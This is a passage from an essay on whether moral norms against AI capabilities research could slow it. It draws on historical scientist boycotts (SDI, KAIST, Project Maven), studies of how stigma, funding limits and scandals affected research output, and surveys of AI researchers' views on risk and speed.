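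A moral objection doesn't go away when results improve. If Stardust showed that its particles were cheap and harmless, people who fear that geoengineering will weaken efforts to cut emissions would have more reason to worry. But more governments would also be tempted to buy the technology, which would raise the rewards for ignoring the stigma. The taboo on geoengineering weakened without a technical breakthrough, mainly because efforts to cut emissions were failing. A norm against AI capabilities research could weaken in a similar way if people came to see powerful AI as the only answer to some other emergency, such as a war or a pandemic.

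The case against capabilities research is that it works too well, so a campaign against it would take a risk by recruiting critics who call AI useless or overrated. Ridicule does discourage students and investors, but each impressive new model would discredit that part of the campaign's message, and listeners might then distrust the part about danger.

Stigma can also stop people from gathering evidence that might change their minds. SCoPEx would have tested how particles behave in the real stratosphere, which bears on whether geoengineering is safe. In a later essay on cold fusion and scientific reputation, Price extends the trap to warnings about catastrophe. The worst technological risks are likely to be new, rare and hard to study, so the first scientists to take them seriously may look like cranks. This stigma protects dangerous research because it falls on the people who question whether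 the research should be done.

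## Refusing weapons research: missile defence and military AI

Scientists who object to a programme can also organize and publicly refuse to work on it. American physicists did this in 1985 over missile defence, and AI researchers have done it several times since 2018 over military uses of AI. Both groups put pressure on particular government offices, universities or companies, which sometimes gave way, but the weapons work continued elsewhere.

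### The pledge against Star Wars

In March 1983, President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme better known as Star Wars. James Ionson, who ran its grants for universities and small businesses, said academics' involvement would give the programme prestige and make Congress more generous. MIT's president objected that "this university will not be so used", according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*.

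In the summer of 1985, four physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". The signers wrote in the pledge, which the American Physical Society reproduces, that taking the money would lend their universities' names to a dubious programme. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. At the 20 leading physics departments, 57% of the faculty had signed (Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*). The total later passed 7,000 in the United States and 12,000 worldwide, according to a 1988 article by Steve Nadis in Science for the People, a magazine that sympathized with the boycott.

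Most of the signers were not refusing weapons work in general. The historian Sarah Bridger found that only 15% cited a moral objection to weapons research, while two in five objected mainly because they thought the project was technically unsound (Wolfe (2015), in *Wolfe on Bridger, 'Scientists at War'*). Similarly, a survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists, funded by a group opposed to SDI, found that respondents opposed deploying the system by 62% to 23% but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. Some of this opposition could have faded if the technology had started to work.

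Many signatories gave up little by signing. Ionson said the vast majority worked in fields that had nothing to do with SDI, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. But some made sacrifices. Harrison Barrett of the University of Arizona moved away from optical computing after 20 years because the military had become so interested in it.

People at government and industrial laboratories found it hard to take the pledge, because they seldom chose who funded their work and might have had to resign. More than 2,100 of them signed a milder letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Employees of a frontier AI company would have the same difficulty with a pledge against capabilities research.

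The organizers did not try to punish anyone who took SDI funding. Vera Kistiakowsky, who had circulated the pledge at MIT, saw little value in continuing to push it and didn't want to harass people who had declined to sign. David Wright, one of the four who started it, said that most scientists went back to their classes and research once the issue felt less urgent. So the pledge showed what physicists thought of SDI, but it did little to penalize those who disagreed and worked on it.

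### Who took the money

The SDI office had plenty of other applicants. In the first months of 1986, it received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research and could fund about 10% of them. If the proposals were of similar size, about nine in ten applicants would have had to withdraw before any money went unspent. The quality of the research might have suffered sooner, but Ionson said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one".

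Some of those who accepted were at the same universities as the protesters. J. R. Shealy, an engineer at Cornell, used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals (Charles, *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*). Others were at less famous universities. D Magazine reported that the University of Texas at Dallas won a large contract to work on a gamma-ray laser. At Tufts University, a large majority of the faculty voted against allowing SDI research on campus, but the administration said it was not university policy to prohibit research of any kind.

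Universities also did very little of the work. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), a report by Congress's spending auditors, covers about $959 million in fiscal 1985 contracts that officials had sorted by type of contractor. Businesses received 83.4% of this money and universities 1.9%. The figures are incomplete and mostly predate the pledge, but they suggest that SDI could have continued nearly all its contracted work even if every university had refused. As one SDI official pointed out, very little of the programme was basic research.

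Bridger describes a similar pattern after the Vietnam War. Student and faculty protests led some leading universities to cut their ties with military laboratories, and less prestigious universities, such as Northeastern in Boston, took on more defence research. The laboratories' staff became younger, more conservative and more compliant, partly because people with doubts stayed away and partly because managers got rid of older employees to save money. This looks like adverse selection, but Hymans (2016) points out in a review of *Scientists at War* that Bridger mainly read the papers of elite scientists, which can't show that scientists at less prestigious universities worried less about their work.

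### What the pledge changed in Congress

In October 1987, a spokesman for the SDI office said that the boycott had had "absolutely no impact". But a year earlier, the programme's director, General James Abrahamson, had admitted that the opponents' signature drive was "having a lot of impact" and that he would have liked many of the signers on his side.

Congress did cut the president's requests. It approved $3.5 billion for fiscal 1987. He had asked for $4.8 billion according to Scribner's *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, or $5.35 billion according to Physics Today. Scribner attributes Congress's reluctance to SDI's declining technical credibility and to a dispute over the treaty that limited missile defences. The pledge probably contributed to the loss of credibility, but so did several expert reports. One, by the American Physical Society, concluded that scientists would need at least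 ten years just to find out whether weapons such as lasers could provide a defence. A congressional aide told Nadis that he could not separate the boycott's effect from everything else.

A large effect from the pledge is less likely because Congress had cut the fiscal 1985 request by about a fifth before the pledge existed, and the $3.5 billion for 1987 was still about 27% more than SDI had received the year before.

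Historians mostly think the boycott failed in its main aim. Wolfe writes that it healed the divisions Vietnam had caused among physicists but did not stop the Pentagon from investing billions. In Bridger's view, scientists had lost most of their influence over defence policy by the 1980s, because the government no longer depended on a few elite universities. Hymans suggests two other causes: professors had lost power to administrators within their own universities, and many of Reagan's supporters cared less about scientific authority.

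The United States never built the shield that Reagan described, largely because nobody could make it work and the Cold War ended. But Congress has kept funding missile defence, authorizing more than $415 billion since 1983, including about $30 billion in 2024 (Cirincione, 2024, in *The Long, Sad History of Weapons in Space*).

### A university that gave way within hours

In February 2018, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), one of South Korea's top universities, opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times (2018) reported that 25 KAIST researchers would take part and that the partners were joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms, which would find and attack targets without human control.

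Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, and his colleagues first privately asked KAIST for assurances, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. They got none, and more than 50 researchers in 30 countries announced a boycott on 4 April. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to its research until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control", as the Future of Life Institute (2018) quoted their letter. The president did so within hours (Global News, *Scientists threaten to boycott South Korean university over AI weapons*). The researchers ended the boycott five days later (Times Higher Education, *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*, 2018).

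KAIST gave up very little. Park (2018) reported in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* that it kept its partnership with Hanwha and its other defence research. The centre still planned to develop navigation for an unmanned submarine, and Walsh wondered how anyone could control such a vessel when it was underwater and out of contact. KAIST denied that it had intended to build autonomous weapons. If that was true, the boycott produced a public promise but did not stop any project.

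Military research at KAIST has since grown. In May 2023, the South Korean army moved a research centre with an AI and cyber division onto the campus, the first time it had placed one of its organizations inside a civilian research institution (Lee, 2023, *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST*). Two months later, another Hanwha company opened a centre there to work on self-driving military vehicles, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*. Neither project necessarily breaks the promise, since a vehicle can drive itself without selecting targets. But the boycott did not make military AI disreputable in South Korea.

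KAIST yielded quickly because it needed the boycotters' cooperation and could not easily get it elsewhere. A university depends on foreign colleagues for joint papers, visiting posts and its reputation, and money cannot readily replace the goodwill of leading researchers in its field. The SDI office, by contrast, needed competent researchers, and thousands had applied.

The demands also differed in scale. Walsh's group asked for a promise that let the centre stay open, while the physicists wanted the government to abandon one of the president's favourite projects. KAIST might have resisted much longer if the boycotters had asked it to give up all military research.

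### Google and Project Maven

On the day of the KAIST boycott, the *New York Times* reported that thousands of Google employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. About 4,000 people, roughly 5% of the workforce, eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned.

On 1 June 2018, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later, it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work. In October, it withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

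Google was in much the same position as KAIST. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, a trivial sum for the company, and its rivals would have hired any AI researchers who left. So a fairly small share of the staff was able to change the company's policy in about two months.

The protest didn't stop Maven. Palantir, a data-analysis company with long-standing military contracts, took over much of the work, and Microsoft and Amazon worked on parts of it. By February 2024, American forces had used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. That year, Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven software, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google's departure may have delayed the programme, but it also left more business for companies whose staff were less likely to object.

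A simple model in Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, shows how this can discourage restraint. Each institution chooses a level of restraint r, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If its competitors' average restraint is s, its payoff with the model's default numbers is

0.8 × (1 − r) × s + 0.3r − 0.6r².

The first part is the military business it can pick up when competitors hold back, the second is the reputation it gains from restraint, and the third is what restraint costs it. Its best level of restraint, given competitors' restraint s, is r = (0.3 − 0.8s)/1.2, or zero if that is negative. If its competitors show no restraint, it chooses 0.25. If their restraint is above 0.375, it chooses none, because they have left so much business to take. When everyone chooses this way, restraint settles at just 0.15.

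In this model, each institution holds back less when others hold back more, whereas in Bicchieri's account of norms, people hold back because others do. Which account is more realistic probably depends on whether colleagues penalize the firm that takes the work.

Sahoo and colleagues propose giving committees a formal veto over military uses of research and protecting people who refuse. Their model helps explain why voluntary refusals fail. But they assume that a veto produces whatever level of restraint its designers choose, so the model provides no evidence that universities or companies would adopt a veto or obey it.

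### A pledge and a reversal

In July 2018, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, released a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Signers promised not to help develop, make, trade or use them. About 2,400 people and more than 160 organizations initially signed, including Google DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

Like the physicists' pledge, this one covered work that most signers had no plans to do, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept it. It may have kept some skilled people out of the field, but others continued. During the war in Ukraine, arms makers on both sides developed drones that can keep pursuing a target after jamming cuts off the operator. The signers also called for international law against such weapons, but governments had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 2025.

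Google removed its own promise not to use AI for weapons from its principles on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Hassabis and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Dropping the promise didn't in itself break the narrower 2018 pledge. In July, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI each received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

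The conditions that had favoured the Maven protesters had changed by then. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta and Anthropic opened their models to American defence agencies later that year. An employee who disliked such work could no longer assume that a rival company would refuse it. Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024, it dismissed about 50 people, according to the protesters, over sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. About 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter the next month asking the company to end its military contracts, without success.

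A company can change its principles whenever its managers want to. Google's restraint depended on continued pressure from its staff and on its competitors' refusal to take the work, and both had weakened.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic already sold its AI, Claude, to American defence and intelligence agencies before its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and the dispute began when the company's leaders refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI was not reliable enough to control such weapons. He did not object to them in principle, so better AI could remove his objection.

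On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation intended mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Hundreds of people at two rival companies, Google and OpenAI, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. When Anthropic sued the government, more than 30 of them, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting the company. A federal judge in California suspended the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order in April.

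The refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of advanced AI. It may have influenced the terms, since OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Critics thought the wording left too much room for exceptions, and OpenAI tightened the part on surveillance a few days later.

Anthropic's own researchers also complicated the company's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, Curi (2026) reported in October in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. Their influence comes partly from their scarcity, which gives them leverage that the physicists of 1985 did not have over the SDI office. Curi describes pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after AI researchers, so a company has good reason to fear losing them.

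This gives researchers more power over their employer than over the Pentagon. The government can buy from another company, as it did within hours in February, so one company's staff can deny it a particular use of AI only if people at the other companies also refuse.

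## Measured effects of boycotts, scandals and funding limits on research output

Nobody knows whether Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms slowed military AI, because nobody knows how fast the work would have gone without it. In other fields, economists have estimated what would have happened otherwise for a boycott, a funding limit and a large number of scandals.

### How to estimate what would have happened

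The economists mostly use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that scientists in field A published 200 papers a year before a scandal and 180 a year after it. That looks like a loss of 10%. But over the same years, field B, a similar subject without a scandal, grew:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field A (scandal) | 200 | 180 | −20 |
| Field B (no scandal) | 200 | 240 | +40 |
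| Difference between the changes | | | −60 |

If A would otherwise have grown as B did, it would have published 240 papers a year. The scandal therefore reduced its output by 60 papers a year, or 25% of the expected total.

Choosing the comparison field, B, is difficult. Researchers can check whether A and B were growing similarly before the scandal, but not whether they would have continued to without it. B must also be unaffected by the scandal. Suppose A published 180 papers after the scandal and B published 240, 20 of them by people who had left A. Without the scandal, each field would have published 220, so A lost 40 papers and science as a whole lost 20, but comparing the two fields would put A's loss at 60. Comparing AI capabilities research with safety research would overstate the effect of a norm against capabilities work in the same way, because many people who left capabilities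 research would join safety research.

### The boycott after the First World War

In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 scientists with Nobel Prizes, publicly supported their army's conduct in Belgium. After the war, Allied scientists punished colleagues from Germany and the other Central Powers by shutting them out of international associations and conferences. The ban covered every international conference in 1919 and about half in 1925, and it ended in 1926.

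*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses citations in papers from 160 leading journals. After World War I began in 1914, the share of citations that went to recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85%, relative to citations of work from the author's own country.

Iaria and colleagues conclude that most scientists failed to cite the enemy's new work because they didn't know about it, rather than out of spite. Scientists kept citing papers that the enemy had published before the war, which they should also have stopped doing if they were acting out of spite. Leaving out chemists, whose work on poison gas had made them especially hated, hardly changed the result. Date stamps in Harvard's library also support the conclusion. A German chemistry journal that used to arrive about 26 days after publication took about 500 days in 1917, and still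 took about 100 in the early 1920s.

To measure the effect on output, they followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and compared fields that had relied heavily on the enemy's best research with fields that had relied on research at home. For example, 32% of American biochemists' citations of top papers had gone to the other side, mainly to Germany, compared with only 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year after 1914 than they would have if they had kept pace with the biologists. Scientists in fields that had relied on the enemy's research also lost roughly all of their pre-war chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination, although that result depends on only 234 nominees.

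The war could have disrupted some fields more than others for reasons besides lost access to foreign work, but the result held after adjustments for combat and war deaths. Obituaries also showed no unusual number of deaths among the scientists who had relied on foreign work. However, the losses began in 1914, years before the boycott, so the study can't show how much damage the boycott did by itself. Scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries seem to have lost about half as much, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish clearly from no loss or from the larger one. The biochemists and others like them also hadn't caught up by 1930, although by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war. Lost access alone doesn't easily explain this, so perhaps they had also missed years of contacts and training.

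The boycotters punished people for their nationality and their side's conduct in the war, whatever they studied. Nobody thought the research itself, in biochemistry for example, was disreputable. Scientists in the affected fields, including many on the boycotters' own side, published less because they lacked information. A boycott of frontier AI companies could hurt outside researchers in the same way, since safety researchers build on the companies' results. The companies would miss some outside ideas, but they could still read anything that outsiders published.

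### The American limit on stem-cell funding

In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Scientists obtained these cells by destroying embryos, which many Americans consider wrong. Researchers could spend federal money on existing cell lines but not on new ones. As with the later pauses in gain-of-function funding, the government withheld money without banning the work, and scientists could still use private or state funds. Many scientists objected to the restriction, so the moral disapproval came mainly from outside the profession.

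In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured how much research built on 16 important stem cell papers by counting the later papers that cited them. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had made breakthroughs in both subjects in 1998, and laboratories couldn't easily switch from one to the other. Within each subject, they compared American output with output elsewhere. Any general decline in American biology relative to other countries should have affected both subjects, so comparing the two should cancel it out.

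American stem-cell research was about 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was too small to distinguish from zero.

Fred Gage of the Salk Institute was one of the scientists who cut back. He said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field because it had been so time-consuming. A laboratory that wanted to use private money had to raise it and then pay for separate staff, equipment and supplies.

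Richer universities could better afford to continue stem-cell research under the funding limits. Output fell by about 33% on average at the 25 leading American research universities, compared with 46% at other American institutions. After 2003, the leading universities recovered almost completely, while the others recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. State governments contributed little to the early recovery, since the first to fund research projects, New Jersey, did so only in December 2005.

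Working with foreign partners also limited the decline. The number of papers that Americans wrote with colleagues abroad fell in 2001 but not afterwards, whereas the number written by Americans alone fell further. Scientists could do part of a project in a country with looser rules and the rest at home.

The restriction was announced in August, and papers usually appear at least six months after a project starts, so it can't explain much of the first fall in publications, which came that same year. Furman and colleagues point to the uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put grant proposals on hold. They acknowledge that some of the work in the following years may have been discouraged by uncertainty rather than by the policy itself.

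The result also depends on the comparison field. When the researchers used work on adult and animal stem cells instead of RNA interference, American embryonic stem-cell research fell clearly behind only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because scientists could switch between the two kinds of cell. But switching should have made the gap look larger, as it did with fields A and B. The smaller gap may mean that the policy also hurt laboratories that used both kinds of cell, or that American stem-cell science was losing ground for some other reason.

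A similar limit on public funding for AI capabilities research would mostly affect academics, and some of them could continue by working with a company.

### How a scandal affects neighbouring work

In 2005, the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang and his colleagues reported in *Science* that they had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Investigators found fraud, and the journal withdrew the paper within a year. South Korea's government cut its stem-cell funding for five years, and some scientists elsewhere left the field. In 2007, a Harvard group showed that some of the team's lesser claims had been useful.

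In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) tested whether scandals usually do this kind of damage. They collected 1,104 biomedical papers that authors or editors had retracted, then used PubMed keywords to find about 60,000 earlier papers by other people on nearly the same topics. They compared these related papers with about 110,000 others printed next to them in the same journals. Because the related papers already existed, the scandal couldn't have changed their quality, only what other scientists thought of them or of the topic.

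The withdrawn papers lost about 69% of their yearly citations, and the neighbouring papers lost about 6%. The neighbours' loss grew over time, with no sign of recovery. This loss was about 14% in fast-growing fields and 3% in others. The number of new papers on the topic also fell, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health fell by a larger proportion.

Among retracted papers whose results were worthless, those involving deliberate deception reduced citations to related papers by about 8%, while those involving honest mistakes had no effect on average. This looks like stigma, because in both cases other scientists had lost a result they could build on. But a scientist who hears of one fraud may reasonably suspect others in the same field, while a mislabelled chemical in one laboratory is little reason to doubt the work of another.

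Scientists in industry were as ready as academics to stop citing the retracted papers, but they hardly reduced their citations of related work. Azoulay and colleagues think academics cited related work less partly to protect their reputations, since they depend more on what their peers think of them. The researchers can't rule out that academics were also learning that the topic was less promising than it had seemed.

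When a paper was retracted for a reason that left its findings intact, as in most cases of plagiarism, related papers lost no citations. Disgrace alone therefore doesn't seem to have spread to other work. The test is imperfect, because these retractions also include harmless publisher errors. Still, researchers certainly disapprove of plagiarism, so the result is some evidence against expecting a moral objection to make a whole subject unattractive.

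Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger found in *The Career Effects of Scandal* that after a faculty member had a paper retracted, citations of that person's earlier, sound papers fell by 10% on average. The drop was larger for eminent scientists. Readers may have been punishing the author, or they may have concluded that the earlier work was probably weak.

These results apply poorly to AI capabilities research. Readers learn from a withdrawn paper that something doesn't work, which they wouldn't learn from a social norm against the research. Most of the research that such a norm would need to slow also happens in companies, and company scientists reacted least to the damaged reputation of neighbouring work.

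### Students and the oil industry

Petroleum engineering looks like a promising test of whether stigma keeps students out of a field. The number of American undergraduates studying it fell by roughly three-quarters between the mid-2010s and the early 2020s, while young people grew more worried about climate change.

However, oil had also become a much riskier career. The price fell from above $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in early 2016. Companies laid off many thousands of workers, and did so again when the pandemic cut demand in 2020. Enrolment had also collapsed after the price fell in the 1980s, long before most students had heard of climate change. The economists Luyi Han and John Winters found that during that earlier boom and bust, students moved into petroleum engineering and geology when the industry did well and out again when it did badly, especially if they came from states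 that produced a lot of energy.

Enrolment in 2022 suggests a somewhat larger role for stigma. Oil passed $100 again and starting salaries were among the highest for any degree, but enrolment stayed near its low point. Students may have disliked the industry, but they may also have remembered the layoffs or doubted that a career lasting until the 2060s was safe if governments meant to phase out oil. That last worry is financial, even though climate policy causes it.

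No study seems to separate the effect of climate stigma from the effects of pay and job prospects in petroleum engineering. Researchers could offer students jobs with the same salary and security in different industries and measure how much extra pay they wanted to work in oil. The Swiss experiments on immoral work did something similar with small sums.

Even a clear answer about whether students avoid an industry wouldn't show how much their absence slows it. American oil production rose from about 9 million barrels a day in 2014 to about 13 million in 2023 because companies learned to get more from each well.

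### How large and lasting the effects were

| Event | Estimated loss | How long it lasted | Causes other than moral disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| War and boycott | About a third of papers in a field such as American biochemistry | At least until 1930 | War, missing journals |
| Stem-cell funding limit | 59% of expected American output at worst | Mostly gone by 2007 | Less money, political uncertainty |
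| Withdrawn papers | About 6% of citations to neighbouring work | Years, with no sign of recovery | Doubts about the findings |
| Fall in petroleum engineering | About three-quarters of students | Into the early 2020s | Oil prices, layoffs |

None of these figures isolates the effect of a moral norm. The largest losses happened when people also lost something they needed, such as foreign journals, grants or secure jobs. The 6% loss after retractions comes closest to an effect of reputation, but it reflects both stigma and reasonable doubt. It also doesn't mean that progress fell by 6%, because some authors may have kept using work they preferred not to cite.

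National figures can exaggerate the effect on a field as a whole. If the United States would have done 40% of the world's stem-cell research and fell 40% short, world output would have dropped by 16%, assuming other countries did only what they had planned. If they did more because the Americans did less, the drop would have been smaller, and comparing American output with theirs would overstate the American shortfall.

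A better test would need a norm that appeared suddenly, in a field with a good comparison group, while funding and rules stayed the same. The appeal against mirror life in December 2024 had a clear date, but several funders withdrew their support soon afterwards, and the field had too few laboratories for a reliable count. Without such a test, the most direct evidence of a norm's separate effect comes from scientists' reports of what they avoid and why.

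## What scientists and AI researchers say in surveys

Scientists are not always aware of what they avoid. Kempner, Perlis and Merz (2005), in *Forbidden Knowledge*, planned to survey how often researchers held back from a topic, but dropped the plan after ten trial interviews in which few people could easily recall deciding not to pursue something. Surveys therefore probably miss part of a norm's effect, such as its influence on students who never considered a disreputable topic seriously enough to reject it.

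### Work that scientists say they avoid

Kempner, Perlis and Merz held long interviews with 41 of the 95 academics they approached at leading American universities. They chose fields where controversy was likely, such as microbiology, sociology and research on drugs and alcohol. Nearly half felt constrained by formal rules, but interviewees said informal pressure affected them most. About 42% said others had targeted their work for censure. Several studied mice or yeast instead of dogs because they feared animal-rights groups. One knew of a graduate student who lost a job offer after working on a study of race and intelligence.

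Much of this pressure came from activists, politicians and journalists rather than colleagues. The clearest sign of a shared professional norm was one interviewee's remark that "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen." Within ten years, Fouchier and Kawaoka did something close to that with bird flu. Either the norm was weaker than the interviewee thought, or scientists made exceptions for research meant to prevent a pandemic.

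Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, measured how common avoidance was in one group of researchers after a political attack, which interviews with 41 people in controversial fields can't show. In July 2003, a congressman proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House rejected the proposal by two votes. That autumn, a congressional staff member accidentally sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants to 157 researchers, mostly for work on sexual behaviour and drug use. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the list. NIH reviewed the grants, defended them all and cancelled none.

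Three years later, Kempner sent a survey to all 162 researchers named in the affair, and 82 of them (51%) replied:

- 51% had removed words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of later grant applications.
- 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them.
- 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive. One moved from single people with minority sexual preferences to married heterosexual couples.
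- Four people, about 5%, had changed jobs. Two took posts with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research.

The best figure in these surveys for work that scientists gave up under pressure is the 17% who dropped studies. But the pressure came from politicians who might have influenced their funding, so the figure tells us little about disapproval from colleagues. That survey also had no comparison group, and researchers often drop projects for other reasons. Fear probably kept some people from replying, since three refused in case someone subpoenaed the data.

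The attack made some researchers more determined. About 10% felt proud to be on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Condemnation from outside AI could have the same effect on capabilities researchers, especially if their colleagues admired them for putting up with it.

The most common response was to change the wording and continue the research. One researcher explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". A capabilities researcher could relabel a project as safety research just as easily. Such relabeling would also undermine any attempt to measure the norm by counting papers or grants. Kempner points out that one could no longer tell from a keyword search of NIH's database whether funding for research on sexuality had fallen.

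### What stigma does to honest disagreement

In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) studied pressure inside a profession. In late 2021, they invited 4,603 professors at 133 leading universities to take part, and 470 (about 10%) answered at least some questions. The professors rated ten conclusions that their colleagues had described as taboo, such as the claim that men and women have different psychological characteristics because of evolution.

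Professors' average reluctance to share their opinions at work ranged from 26 to 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, depending on the conclusion in question. These averages don't show how many professors kept quiet. They also concern what professors say, which may differ from what they choose to study.

Tenured professors are hard to dismiss, but they were as reluctant as untenured professors, with both groups averaging about 40. Professors most feared attacks on social media, ostracism and insulting labels, and tenure doesn't protect against those. Similarly, a well-paid AI researcher with secure prospects might still care a great deal about colleagues' disapproval.

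For nine of the ten conclusions, psychologists who thought the conclusion was true were more reluctant to speak than those who didn't. Anyone listening to psychologists at a conference would therefore underestimate how many believe these conclusions. If a norm against capabilities research had the same effect, researchers who thought the danger was small would keep quiet, and AI researchers as a group would seem more worried than they were.

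Geoffrey Miller, who helped carry out this study, predicted and encouraged a moral backlash against AI in a 2023 essay. He has therefore helped document the harms of stigma in psychology while recommending stigma against AI. These positions are compatible if AI is dangerous enough to justify the harms, but someone who doubts the danger will see them as a good reason to oppose stigmatizing AI.

A slim majority of the psychologists (52%) said that scholars should be completely free to pursue research questions without institutions punishing them for their conclusions, while 46% said it was complicated. About 42% said that nobody should ever suppress a finding in social science, but most would accept it in some cases: 34% if there was evidence that nothing else could prevent the harm, and 18% if there was clear evidence of harm. Many scientists might accept a norm against capabilities research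 on similar terms, but its supporters would first have to produce strong evidence.

Younger academics seem more willing to punish colleagues. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites surveys in the United States, Britain and Canada in which 9% to 25% of academics and 43% of PhD students supported campaigns to dismiss scholars over controversial findings. This willingness could help a new norm spread, but it would also make life harder for a student who disagreed with the norm.

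Scientists may prefer informal limits to laws. Inside Defense's *Dual Awareness* describes a survey of American life scientists about research that others could misuse. Most wanted their professional societies to adopt a code of conduct, while only a minority supported more federal oversight.

### How fast AI researchers want to go

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 researchers who had recently written papers on AI. About four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). But those who disagreed don't necessarily want to slow down, since some may only want companies to test their products for longer.

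Few of the researchers expected AI to bring more risks than benefits. Tech Brew reports that 9% did, while 54% expected more benefits and 33% expected about as much of each. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked people to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3.4% named an existential risk, such as human extinction, compared with 10.6% who named malicious use and 8.8% who named misinformation. The speed of development most worried 1.6%, and 1% worried most that progress might slow down.

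This question doesn't measure how many researchers take extinction seriously, because someone who gives it a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation today. But the answers suggest that a campaign based only on extinction would start with few committed supporters. Other complaints are more common. Two-thirds of the researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities.

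About half (51%) thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most tasks, was inevitable. Those who did were more likely than the others to worry most about extinction or losing control of AI, but also more likely to want rapid development. People have less reason to give up a job to prevent AGI if they expect it to arrive anyway.

Most researchers also seem to oppose a halt. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), surveyed 475 people, two-thirds of them academics. Of these, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, while 23% prioritized AGI. But about 70% opposed halting research aimed at AGI until people could fully control such systems. Most researchers may therefore want more care but not a halt. They might support a norm against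 releasing a poorly tested model, but probably not one against capabilities research as a whole.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build AGI: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. They agreed little, even within the same type of job. About 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Such people might welcome more safety research but see no reason to shun a colleague who works on capabilities.

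The best-known figures on extinction come from late 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but some people gave much higher numbers, so the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Critics, including those in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, thought the survey's design made the answers too alarming.

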